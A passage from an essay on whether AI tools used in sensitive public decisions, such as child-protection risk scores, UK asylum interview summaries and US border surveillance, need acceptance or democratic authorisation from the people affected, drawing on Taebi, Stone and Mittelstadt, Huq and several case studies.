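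A weaker and more plausible requirement is that the people concerned should be able to understand the tool's reasons and find them reasonable, even if they would have weighed them differently. A linear model might meet it for some people despite its faults, because a list of weights is easy to publish and dispute. A more faithful model with many curves and exceptions could be harder for a patient to follow.

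None of these kidney studies tested either requirement directly. Researchers could show participants two tools that recommend the same patients, one that follows the participants' own rules and one that follows published rules they don't share, and ask which they would accept. They could then repeat the test with patients who would miss out on a kidney under both tools.

The interviews suggest that people would not want an AI tool to decide alone, even if it reasoned well. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Several said that a person should make the final decision, and some feared that an AI would lack empathy.

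## Should acceptance by those affected be a condition of use?

Suppose a county receives reports about 1,000 children, each from a different family, and 100 of the children are in danger. The county has a risk score and two possible rules for using it to decide which families to investigate. Under Rule A, the county would find 80 of the children in danger but also investigate 180 families needlessly. Under Rule B, it would find 50 of the children in danger and investigate 150 families needlessly.

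| | Children in danger found | Children in danger missed | Needless investigations | Families correctly left alone | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 80 | 20 | 180 | 720 | 800 |
| Rule B | 50 | 50 | 150 | 750 | 800 |

Both rules are right 80 per cent of the time. The county can't use accuracy to choose between them, because a missed child and a needless investigation each count as one error. With Rule A, the county would find 30 more children but also carry out 30 more needless investigations, and whether that is a good exchange is a moral question.

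Most people would probably find this choice easy and pick rule A. The choice is harder if a rule C finds 90 of the children but needlessly investigates 300 families, which makes it right only 69 per cent of the time. Compared with rule A, rule C finds 10 more children for 120 more needless investigations, so anyone who thinks missing a child in danger is more than 12 times as bad as a needless investigation should prefer rule C. A paediatrician might well think so, though a parent who has been through an investigation might disagree. The county could weight the two errors differently, as the Wisconsin bail study did, but somebody would have to choose the weight.

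A better score would help. It might allow a rule that found 90 children with only 50 needless investigations, which is at least as many children as any of the other three rules would find, with far fewer needless investigations. The county would still have to decide what counts as danger, how many more needless investigations it would accept to find the last 10 children, and whether it matters if nearly all of the 50 families are poor.

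### What the county owes a family it investigates

These examples support a short argument:

1. People who make a decision that seriously burdens someone must be able to justify it to that person.
2. Accuracy on a measure that the decision-makers chose doesn't justify the decision to that person, who may reasonably object to the measure.
3. So when an accurate tool contributes to such a decision, the decision-makers need some further justification.

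A county using rule A may needlessly investigate a mother whom it would have left alone under rule B. A good answer to her is that the county finds 30 more children in danger with rule A, that it thinks their safety is worth the extra visits, and that it applies the same rule to every family. Telling her that rule A is 80 per cent accurate would not justify the choice, because rule B is just as accurate.

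Not everyone accepts that the county owes her an answer. A consequentialist, who thinks the right decision is the one with the best results, could say that the county should use rule A if it does the most good, whether or not it can justify this to her. But a consequentialist also has to decide how bad a needless investigation is before judging which result is best, so accuracy alone won't satisfy them either.

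The argument shows that the county needs more than accuracy, but not that it needs the mother's acceptance. Whether the county could justify the decision to her depends on how good its reasons are, not on whether she accepts them. She may reject excellent reasons because she is angry about a false report, or accept a visit because an official wrongly told her that the score never makes mistakes.

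Even if the county must justify its use of AI, concluding that those affected must accept it takes another premise. That premise could be that their acceptance is good evidence that the county's reasons are sound, or that the county has no right to settle such a trade-off for them unless they authorize it.

### How acceptance and ethics can correct each other

The philosophers of technology Ibo van de Poel and Behnam Taebi have worked out how people's acceptance could serve as evidence in this way. Both use wide reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls introduced and Norman Daniels developed. A person using it compares their moral judgements about particular cases, their general moral principles, and background theories such as a theory of justice. Where these conflict, they revise whichever part seems least secure until everything fits together.

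Taebi places acceptance at the level of judgements about cases and ethical acceptability at the level of theory, with principles in between that have to fit both. He describes van de Poel's view as slightly different, in that acceptance is itself an equilibrium, in which people keep their judgements and adjust their principles and theories to match. Acceptability requires them to criticise those judgements too, from the standpoint of several moral theories. Van de Poel's notion of acceptability is therefore wider and includes acceptance, whereas Taebi keeps the two apart and looks for principles to connect them.

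Taebi's example is nuclear waste, but the method would apply to a risk score in much the same way. Suppose parents object that the score counts their past requests for help against them. Their judgement suggests the principle that agencies shouldn't penalise people for using public services. The county may start from a theory that puts protecting children first, which suggests using any record that predicts danger. If leaving out those requests hardly changed which children the score flagged, the county would have good reason to revise its principle. If leaving them out meant missing many children in danger, some parents might revise their judgement.

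The nuclear case shows why Taebi thinks acceptance alone is not enough. Several countries could share one underground store for their waste. This would benefit future generations, because engineers could choose the safest rock and there would be fewer dangerous sites. But one country would have to take the others' waste, and a poor country might agree because it needs the money. A survey there could find wide acceptance even though the arrangement was unjust.

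Taebi suggests asking people in every country to answer as if the store would be in theirs. He expects this to produce very cautious answers, but thinks it would make any agreement fair to everyone. The idea is harder to use in child protection. People would have to imagine themselves both as the parent facing a needless investigation and as the child whom nobody visits, and caution on behalf of one puts the other at risk.

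Taebi accepts that the method may not produce agreement and may only reveal where people disagree and why. He gives acceptance a modest role. If several solutions are ethically defensible, the most defensible, other things being equal, is one that the people exposed to the risk support. That seems right for a choice like the one between rules A and C, on which reasonable people differ. Under this approach, public support can't make a rule acceptable if no plausible moral view supports it.

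*Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems* (Moesker and Pesch, 2025) examines three projects that introduced the reuse of water for drinking. It concludes that even an ideal form of participation can't ensure ethical acceptability if nobody examines how the organisers have defined the problem, because a narrow definition can favour one solution from the start. For example, a county could consult families for months about rules A, B and C without asking whether the money would do more good paying for help at home.

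### Who has the right to decide?

The premise that a county needs people's authority to settle the trade-off is about what political philosophers call legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that research on automated decisions often confuses legitimacy with public approval or good performance. They borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who may exercise a power, how they should exercise it, and for what ends. Legitimacy concerns the first of these, while accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern the second.

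Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a system's accuracy doesn't entitle anyone to use it on other people. They give the example of two friends, one who invests well and another who spends impulsively. The first would manage the second's money better than the second does, with good intentions and proper care, but that doesn't give her the right to manage it.

The example fits child protection imperfectly, because a child's safety isn't only the parents' business in the way the friend's money is hers, and somebody has to decide for the child. A closer parallel would be a neighbour who is better than the county's workers at telling which children are in danger. She still can't enter homes and question families, because nobody has given her the authority.

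Some philosophers think that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. On this view, a county with the best available tool needs nobody's permission. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that people still have a complaint even when things go well, because they can ask why this person gets to decide. Their reply works well against the neighbour, but less obviously against a county that already has the legal authority to investigate.

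Stone and Mittelstadt accept that existing authority often carries over. A company that may lawfully set insurance premiums may need no new permission to set them with software. In their view, new authority is necessary when a tool gives power to someone new or changes the power itself. Their example is COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, which gave its developer, Northpointe, an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. (They note that another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, disagrees, because governments use such tools within systems that were already coercive.)

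By that standard, the Colorado county probably needed some new authorisation, since outside developers built the model and agreed with the agency on what information to use. But it is hard to say how big a change must be to require authorisation. A redesigned paper form also affects how workers decide, and few people would think it needs public approval.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider consent, public reason and democratic authorisation as sources of authority. Consent must be informed and voluntary, but for sensitive decisions it is often neither. People can't consent to a tool they haven't heard of, and a defendant can't take his case to a court that doesn't use risk scores. Poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so if legitimacy depended on consent, they would be the most likely to face illegitimate systems.

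Public reason is Rawls's idea that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Those in power must justify these essentials with reasons that citizens share despite their different religions and philosophies. Rawls intended public reason for basic matters such as freedom of speech. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it can settle more detailed questions, such as how to balance the two kinds of error in predicting reoffending. The same difficulty would arise with rules A and C, because everyone can agree that children's safety and family privacy both matter and still disagree about whether one more child is worth 12 more needless investigations.

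Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives each citizen equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Legislators already let insurers set premiums, subject to conditions such as a ban on discrimination, and leave the calculations to experts. They could do the same for automated decisions, without a referendum on statistical models. Since real democracies never give everyone equal influence, Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

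Citizens can't meaningfully authorise a system unless they can find out what it does. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that people who exercise high-stakes power must be able to explain their decision systems to "a reasonably competent citizen". For Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, such an explanation revealed that the system applied rules it should never have used. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) adds that the opacity of advanced AI makes its authority hard to establish in the eyes of the people subject to it.

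Lazar's requirement is demanding, but a county could meet it even if the citizen dislikes the explanation. It would have to publish the figures for rules A, B and C and say which it chose and why. The mother might still think the county chose wrongly, but she would know what to argue against.

### When people accept a harm or refuse a benefit

Requiring acceptance means little if those affected are not properly informed and consulted. Taebi describes a company that planned a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana and asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility". The company never told them exactly what kind of plant it would be or gave them a figure for the risk. It also consulted communities farther away and overlooked the opinions of those closest to the proposed sites. Communities nominated sites, but it would be odd to say they had accepted the risk.

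People also turn down things that would help them. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) mentions Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgement, which found such pipes at a far lower rate. In child protection, a refusal could lead to deaths. If the Colorado estimate of 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury is roughly right, some children will suffer preventable injuries if a county drops its score because parents dislike it.

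How much weight a refusal should carry depends on who bears the risk. A patient who refuses an accurate diagnostic tool mostly risks her own health, and doctors already let competent adults make worse choices. When a parent refuses a risk score, the danger falls on the child, so the parent's refusal should carry much less weight. Flint falls in between, because neighbours share the consequences of a poor search for bad pipes.

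Stone and Mittelstadt offer another way to handle the worst cases. They think a sufficiently important purpose can justify using a power that isn't legitimate. South Africa's apartheid government, for example, had no right to rule, but it could still justifiably enforce the law against murder. By analogy, a county that never got proper authority to use a score might be right to keep using it if it prevents serious injuries, but the county would still have to get that authority.

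A refusal may also be less about the tool than it seems. Scheer and Sonnberger's *Addressing "the ones behind"* (2026) mainly argues that people who accept or reject a technology are really judging those responsible for it. This is easy to believe in Flint, where officials had earlier assured residents that contaminated water was safe. If residents distrusted the city, better figures on the tool's hit rate were unlikely to persuade them, and their refusal was less foolish than it looks.

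This goes too far as a general theory. Scheer and Sonnberger reason that nobody addresses a protest to a power station, since it can't reply. But protesters may address the people responsible and still be complaining about the smoke. Scheer and Sonnberger also draw their examples mainly from energy. In the experiment by Schenk and colleagues, an organisation's high ranking made its AI only slightly more acceptable, though a highly ranked organisation is not necessarily a trustworthy one.

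Organisations can also produce acceptance on purpose. Taebi quotes a proposal to study people's attitudes and use marketing methods to introduce new technologies successfully, and he objects that this shifts the question from why people reject something to how to make them accept it. Acceptance can develop without such efforts, too. Stone and Mittelstadt note that people become reluctant to question institutions that are part of their daily lives, so a score that shocked parents at first might seem normal by its tenth year.

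*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a subtler problem, in which a system ranks the options or classifies a family's need before anyone asks the family what it wants. If the family then agrees or doesn't appeal, it seems to have chosen freely, but the system has already determined which options seem realistic. Ji mainly discusses decisions about the direction of one's own life, but the point also applies to a benefits claimant who accepts a package of support without learning what else was available.

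Counting only informed and free acceptance is sensible, but it changes the condition. If the county discounts every parent who is misinformed, pressured or merely used to the system, it may have few left to ask. It will then have to estimate what the others would accept if they knew more and were free to refuse. This is close to asking whether the county could justify the rule to them, and the county can get the answer wrong in its own favour.

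### Who can object, and who can block?

A majority can accept a rule because its harms will fall on other people. Voters in a comfortable suburb might approve rule C without much thought if nearly all of the 300 needless investigations happened in one poor neighbourhood. Taebi mentions wind farms that the wider public supported but people living nearby opposed, and Dong and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap between benefit claimants and everyone else.

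So a general poll can't replace the views of the people a tool will be used on. Asking only them isn't enough either, because the needlessly investigated families aren't the only people with something to lose. The 20 children whom rule A misses have the strongest complaint, but they are in no position to make it. Kidney patients who lose their place in a ranking are affected as much as those who gain one.

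A workable view is that anyone seriously burdened by a tool is entitled to demand reasons, and that the strength of their objection depends on how large the burden is and whether the objection is sound. A parent who points out that the score counts therapy at a public clinic as a warning sign, while private therapy doesn't appear in its records, has a serious complaint, however she feels about computers. Social workers also have a claim, because they must put their names to the decisions. A taxpayer who only finds the tool unnatural may vote against it, but he can't complain that the county has wronged him in the way it might have wronged the parent.

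People can have a right to object to a decision without having the power to block it. Taebi cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that informed consent in medicine gives each patient a veto, and that it would be unrealistic to give one to everyone affected by an engineering project. Even if each of 1,000 families independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a rule, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 1 in 23,000.

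Giving the veto to a group, such as an association of parents, would avoid this problem, but the association's leaders could then overrule both the parents who disagree with them and the children. If somebody blocks the score, the county's teams will carry on deciding without it, and no family ever consented to that arrangement. Requiring acceptance only for new tools therefore favours existing practice, including its mistakes.

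### Consenting to a tool or to a way of choosing tools

In some cases people can refuse a tool without blocking it for anyone else. *The right to human decision*, a paper on law and ethics, distinguishes the rights to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and to exclude machines from certain decisions. Opting out comes closest to individual consent. A patient could ask her doctor to diagnose her without AI, while other patients could still choose to have it used.

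Letting people opt out works when one person's case can be separated from everyone else's. It works badly for a kidney exchange, where taking one patient out of the ranking changes the chances of the others. It would be worse in child protection, because a parent who was hurting a child would have the most to gain from opting out of an accurate score. Someone who opts out also needs a reasonable alternative. If a benefits office takes three days with the machine and four months with an official, few claimants can wait for the official.

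For shared decisions, it makes more sense to ask for consent to a fair procedure for choosing tools. People often accept results they dislike, such as a lost election, because they think the process was fair. A fair procedure could also settle the choice between rules A and C, which argument alone probably can't. The mother could have voted for a lower limit on needless investigations and lost, which is better than finding out that a software company set the limit.

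The move from tools to procedures has a weakness, because most people never consented to the procedure. They were born in the county or moved there for work. Saying that they would have consented to a procedure this fair again replaces actual acceptance with what someone could justify to them. Stone and Mittelstadt avoid the problem by basing democratic authority on equal influence instead of consent. If every citizen has the same say, none can complain that others are ruling over them as inferiors, even if some never agreed to the system.

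An equal vote may be little comfort to a small group that always loses. If the needless investigations keep falling on the same neighbourhood, its residents can fairly say that the procedure has failed them. A fair procedure therefore needs some limits on what a majority may impose, such as rules against discrimination. Parents whom investigators visit repeatedly also know things about the score that most voters don't, which is a reason to hear from them before the vote.

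The procedure must also address the moral choices built into a tool, such as the balance between missed children and needless investigations. A law that allows the county to use "predictive tools" would authorise rules A, B and C alike. If legislators leave the balance to the developers, they have authorised the software but not that moral choice. Experts can work out what each balance would mean in practice, but they have no special authority to choose one.

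A fair procedure can't guarantee a good result, and voters may reject an AI tool that would have saved lives. Democracies also reject vaccines, road safety laws and new hospitals, and few people conclude that experts should impose them without asking. The risk of such mistakes is a reason to present the evidence honestly before people decide, and to let them reconsider later.

### Decisions that belong to people

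Some people, including Pope Leo XIV (2026), hold that certain decisions should stay with human beings however well machines perform. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, an address to AI scientists and other experts, he said that "certain decisions must never be delegated" (English wording from Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He warned that a person whose name is on a target list or in a border control database may become "a mere data point", and he urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

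The Pope's demand is less sweeping than that sentence suggests. For decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force, he asks for "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", which leaves room for tools that advise. The Colorado teams, who could ignore the score and had to agree among themselves, might well satisfy him, but a clerk who confirms every high score would not. He also wants people to be able to challenge decisions about the development and use of AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

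There are good reasons for the categorical view, and they don't depend on how often the machine is right. A human judge can answer for a sentence in a way that software can't, and the Pope fears that giving AI legal personhood would leave victims facing "a faceless entity". Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. One could add that a criminal sentence expresses a community's condemnation, and it is doubtful that a system belonging to no community can condemn anyone.

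The categorical view that some decisions belong to people doesn't depend on acceptance. If sentencing belongs to people, it would still belong to them after a referendum in which 90 per cent voted to hand it to a machine. The view therefore doesn't support making acceptance a condition of use, although the two often appear together. Someone who holds both has to say which takes priority when the public is happy to delegate.

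Huq replies that human decisions must pass the same tests. In his 2020 article, he considers whether accuracy, the chance to take part and hear reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, or the wider effects on society could justify a general right to a human decision, and concludes that none of them does. He instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that respects due process, privacy and equality.

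*A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), a sympathetic essay by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, sets out some of Huq's comparisons between human and machine decisions. Police officers often stop people in the street without giving reasons. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. Huq also argues that an overworked official who judges someone hastily, or dislikes them, may offend their dignity more than an impersonal machine would. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions where those are better.

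In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) similarly concludes that the European version of the right, in Article 22 of the GDPR, has failed in all its aims, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity. He wants the law to support human agency by other means as well as by keeping humans in the loop.

These replies succeed against anyone who defends human decisions by describing an ideal judge, but they don't show that a machine should take over whenever the actual judge falls short. Solove and Matsumi criticise the assumption that, because people decide badly, replacing or assisting them with machines will improve decisions. If the same test applies to humans and machines, it also has to cover who has the authority to decide. Predicting reoffending better than the judge doesn't give a law student, or a model, the authority to pass sentence.

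Categorical rules also need careful wording. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid, says that the system may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The rule is meant to allow machine errors that cause a wasted trip, but not errors that deprive someone of aid. This is a good rule as long as someone reviews every case in the queue. If the aid runs out after 500 of 800 families, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 300. In child protection, the machine doesn't even have a safe option, since a wrong visit harms a family and a wrong decision not to visit may harm a child.

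Huq and the Pope disagree less than they seem to. Huq would not use machines for decisions that require "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", though he would let them predict risk for bail, sentencing and welfare. A machine could then estimate the danger to each child, but people would have to choose between rules A and C. The remaining dispute is over when people must exercise their judgement, and Huq suggests that the right to a human decision is about timing. Legislators could choose a rule once and let software apply it to every family, or a person could consider each family before the rule takes effect. The case for considering each family is strongest where families differ in ways that nobody thought of when choosing the rule.

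## Is AI used in sensitive decisions without the acceptance of those affected?

Actual cases can test the prediction that agencies eventually have to give up tools that people don't accept. The British government and the US Department of Homeland Security use tools that the people affected never agreed to. Oregon and Amsterdam dropped theirs, and India's Supreme Court has proposed banning some uses.

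### Asylum summaries in Britain

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, interviews people who claim asylum about the persecution they fled. The transcript can be more than 50 pages long. Since 27 April 2026, caseworkers across the country have also had a language model's summary of the transcript. Another tool, in general use since July 2025, finds and summarises official information about conditions in the claimant's country. The minister then responsible told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that caseworkers can't use the interview summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence themselves.

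The government tested the tools in 2024 and published the results in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers who had summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions found about the same quality in both groups.

That second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or had information missing. The pilot therefore can't show what happens to a decision when the caseworker gets a bad summary. The 11 caseworkers interviewed didn't think the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people in the product-rating experiment often underestimated that kind of influence. Critics of the tool often repeat that 23 per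 cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but the survey had only 26 responses, so this is about six people.

After the rollout, specialists no longer read every summary. They checked 203 between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of those failed again. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that obtained the figures, therefore gives two failure rates, 22 per cent from the first review and 15 per cent from the second (quoted in Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*). If the second review is the final verdict, the lower rate is fairer. If the specialists had picked the 203 at random, that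 rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 20 per cent, which is still above the pilot's 9 per cent.

The results aren't directly comparable with the pilot's, though, and the difference in marking probably makes the tool look better. In the pilot, a summary could be removed for missing information alone. The specialists' current marking form includes a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't fail a summary. A summary fails only if it is no use for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. One that accurately described a man's journey but never mentioned his torture might lose marks and still pass.

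The 203 checks are about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 70,000 cases that Open Rights Group estimates the Home Office handled in those months. The true share could be higher, because the Home Office hasn't published the number of summaries. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

Nobody outside the Home Office knows how often a bad summary leads to a wrong decision. The routine quality checks don't show this, because they assess whether the caseworker considered all the evidence, not whether the summary was right. A caseworker who reads the whole transcript may well notice the error. But Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes came from time spent on the transcript, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This is a little too strong, because a good outline can help someone read a long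 document faster. The summaries might even improve decisions, but the pilot was too small and too carefully supervised to show it.

### Which objections would survive a perfect summary?

Some objections are about performance. In The Star's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* (2025), Martha Dark of Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, warned of "potentially lethal consequences" from faulty summaries. This objection would not apply if the summaries were accurate.

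Other objections are harder to classify. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, three barristers object that the tools write new text instead of indexing the existing record, and may filter out something crucial. Johari (2026) adds that the summary reconstructs a person's account without marking where it departs from the original. Better software would fix some of these problems. For example, the designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, and could add them. But even an excellent summary has to leave things out, and part of the caseworker's job is to judge which facts matter in an account of persecution.

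The objection to secrecy would mostly still apply if the AI's summaries were perfect. According to Illingworth, the current minister, Anna Turley, confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell claimants when it has used AI on their case. A claimant may correct the record of her interview, but she can't see the summary of it. Even if the summary had no errors, she would have no way of knowing that. Secrecy does more harm when the tool makes mistakes, because she is the person most likely to notice an omission, such as her second arrest.

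A change of model may soon show which objections depend on errors. OpenAI told the magazine WIRED that in January it will retire GPT-4, which WIRED names as the model behind the tools (Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026)). The published failure rates will then be of little use for judging its replacement. If the new summaries are much better, Dark's complaint will lose force, but claimants will be as uninformed as before.

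Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy objects to machines making decisions about people who have survived terrible circumstances, and better technology wouldn't answer her objection. She told WIRED, "I just don't think it's appropriate that machines are doing that." The Home Office replies that caseworkers make the decisions. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) think this reply misses the point, because the tools produce the text that a caseworker reads before deciding. They are right that a caseworker's approval doesn't restore what a summary left out. The omissions would matter less if caseworkers had to check the summary against the transcript, but Alsherif and Deen say they don't have to.

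The objectors in the British case are all campaigners, lawyers and politicians. Nobody asked the claimants themselves, so they have neither accepted nor refused the tool. Some might welcome it if it meant a faster answer, and others might be horrified.

### What the objections have changed

The objections have not stopped either tool so far. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* (March 2026) reports the barristers' conclusion that failing to inform applicants is likely to break the law. No court has ruled on the question. If a caseworker's involvement counts as meaningful, the specific rights for solely automated decisions don't apply, so a challenge has to rest on other law, such as the rules on fairness, equality and personal data.

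The group then spent six months trying to find out how the tools work. Two MPs put eleven written questions to ministers, and the group made freedom of information requests, some of which the Home Office refused. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026, calls for the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. The Home Office still hasn't published the prompt (the written instructions that tell the model how to summarise) or entered the tools in the government's public register of algorithms, though it says the register entries are coming.

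Regulators have moved slowly. In June, the ICO upheld the Home Office's refusal to release information about how it evaluated the pilot (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Its successor is now investigating a different refusal, to release information about how staff use the tools and what training they get. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but won't confirm that the tools will be among them.

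The public evidence doesn't show that the tools have survived criticism because they work well. The number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026, but most of that year came before the summary tool's general release. Open Rights Group calculates that, since April, monthly decisions have been about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025 and the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29 per cent. These figures don't show that the tool slowed decisions, because a smaller backlog leaves fewer cases to decide and other policies also changed. But the main argument for the summaries is that they save time, and nobody has demonstrated this outside the pilot. The Home Office introduced the tool nationally without claimants' acceptance or good evidence of a benefit.

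### Homeland Security and the human reviewer

In the US, whether a human reviews an AI tool's output can determine whether the tool needs special safeguards. A White House memo of April 2025 requires federal agencies to take extra care with "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must assess such a tool's likely harms, train staff, let affected people appeal and let the public comment.

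The Department of Homeland Security has classed several immigration enforcement tools as not high-impact, although the memo presumes that such tools are. The department argues that staff don't rely fully on the tools' output when deciding what to do. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that nobody can review an AI's output without being influenced by it. She writes in a personal capacity, but works for Democracy Forward, a legal organisation that often opposes the Trump administration in court.

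Froude's best example is a surveillance tower on the border. Its software detects movement, judges whether the object is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. The department says the software "merely alerts" agents to the kinds of thing its developers trained it to find. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. This seems right. An agent who finds a cow can correct a false alarm, but whoever reviews the alerts never sees what the tower ignored. Without the alert, the encounter wouldn't have happened.

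But her general argument goes too far. If any output that influences a person counted as a principal basis for what they do next, every search engine in a government office would be high-impact. Under the memo's wording, someone has to judge how much an output contributes. The weakness is that the agency running the tool judges its own use and has an obvious interest in the answer.

The classification matters for acceptance because it lets an agency skip safeguards including appeals and public comments, two of the few official ways for people to object. Even a high-impact label wouldn't guarantee them, since the agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

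The dispute is about the tools' purpose rather than their accuracy, so better performance might not resolve it. Immigration officers, for example, use an app called ELITE to map "potential deportation targets" in an area. Critics would object to the errors if the app often picked the wrong people, but people who oppose the deportations would probably object more if it were always right, because the officers would find more of the people they were looking for.

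Unlike the British tools, the tower appears in a public inventory, which also gives the department's reasons for classifying it as it did. Publishing those reasons allowed Froude to criticise them, but the department has kept the tools anyway.

### Why Oregon and Amsterdam stopped

In 2018 Oregon began using a child protection screening tool inspired by the one in Allegheny County. Both tools gave hotline workers a risk score to help them choose which families to investigate. In June 2022 the Associated Press reported that Oregon would stop using its tool at the end of that month. Officials had told staff that the change would reduce disparities in who gets investigated. A few weeks earlier, the AP had reported Cheng and colleagues' finding that Allegheny's score, used alone, would have widened the racial gap. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had also raised concerns with the state's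 child protection agency and said such decisions were too important for untested algorithms.

The order of events suggests that the publicity influenced Oregon's decision to drop the algorithm, but the evidence reported in the press was about what another county's tool would have done without the workers. Oregon's spokesman said only that the algorithm wouldn't fit the state's new screening process, and he didn't elaborate on the disparities. Oregon replaced the algorithm with a structured questionnaire that other states already used, rather than returning to unaided judgement.

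Wyden's complaint was about performance, and testing could in principle have answered it. The disparity is harder to deal with because it could persist even if a score predicted perfectly which children the agency would later remove from home. If the agency removed too many children from poor or Black families, the score would carry that pattern into the choice of whom to investigate, and a parent could object to the tool because of its accuracy.

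Amsterdam is the more informative case, because the city seriously tried to build a fair tool and consulted people who might be subject to it. Reporters for MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw covered the case in 2025. The tool, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating for possible fraud or error. The city hoped it would lead to fewer needless investigations and treat people more equally than caseworkers did. The developers left out nationality and gender. When tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged too many people without Dutch nationality, they adjusted the training data to correct this.

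An advisory council that included benefit recipients opposed the project. Its members objected that the tool implied suspicion of welfare applicants, and a more accurate tool would not have removed that objection. The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023.

In the pilot, the bias returned in a different form, with Dutch nationals and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The tool also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The city ended the project because of these results. The council had wanted that outcome, but its objection had not prevented the pilot, and the city might have kept using Smart Check over the council's opposition if the tool had done well.

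### India's draft rules for courts

India's Supreme Court is trying to settle the question before AI tools become common in its courts. On 3 June 2026 it published its draft "Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts" for public comment. The official notice, the court's *Seeking views/suggestions of all stakeholders and the general public* (2026), lists "human primacy" first among the principles. The court's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) gave people longer to respond. The rules are not yet in force, and Jagran's *How Are Indian Courts Changing Amid the Pace of AI?* (2026), a Hindi news article from 24 November, still calls them a draft.

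The draft makes AI "strictly subservient to human judgement and judicial authority" and gives judicial officers alone the final say on law, fact and justice, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). The draft would bar courts from reaching an outcome solely through an algorithm or AI-generated analysis. By itself, that rule would still let a judge consult a risk score, as the judge in Wisconsin did.

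But the draft also contains bans that apply even when a judge makes the final decision. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) describes them as covering risk scores of every kind, including predictions of reoffending and assessments of bail eligibility or witness credibility. These bans "shall not be subject to relaxation or modification by any authority". DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* also lists a ban on opaque "black box" systems wherever someone's liberty or legal rights may be at stake. If adopted, these bans would make the Wisconsin arrangement illegal in India, however well it performed.

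Courts could still use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation and legal research, and lawyers could use it for drafting if they told the court (Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*). These tasks are not entirely separate from judging, because a mistranslated answer can change what a judge believes a witness said, much as a bad summary can change what an asylum caseworker believes.

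According to Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* (2026), the court began work on the draft rules after fake AI-generated judgments turned up in legal proceedings. To address only these errors, the court could have required lawyers and judges to check every citation. The bans on scoring go much further. They rest on a view about who should judge, so the reason for them would remain even if the software never made anything up.

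A permanent ban on AI in sensitive decisions would rule out its benefits along with its risks. Indian courts have more than 56 million cases pending, and some of the people waiting are in jail. In Virginia, software that recommended alternatives to jail seems to have kept some low-risk offenders out of it.

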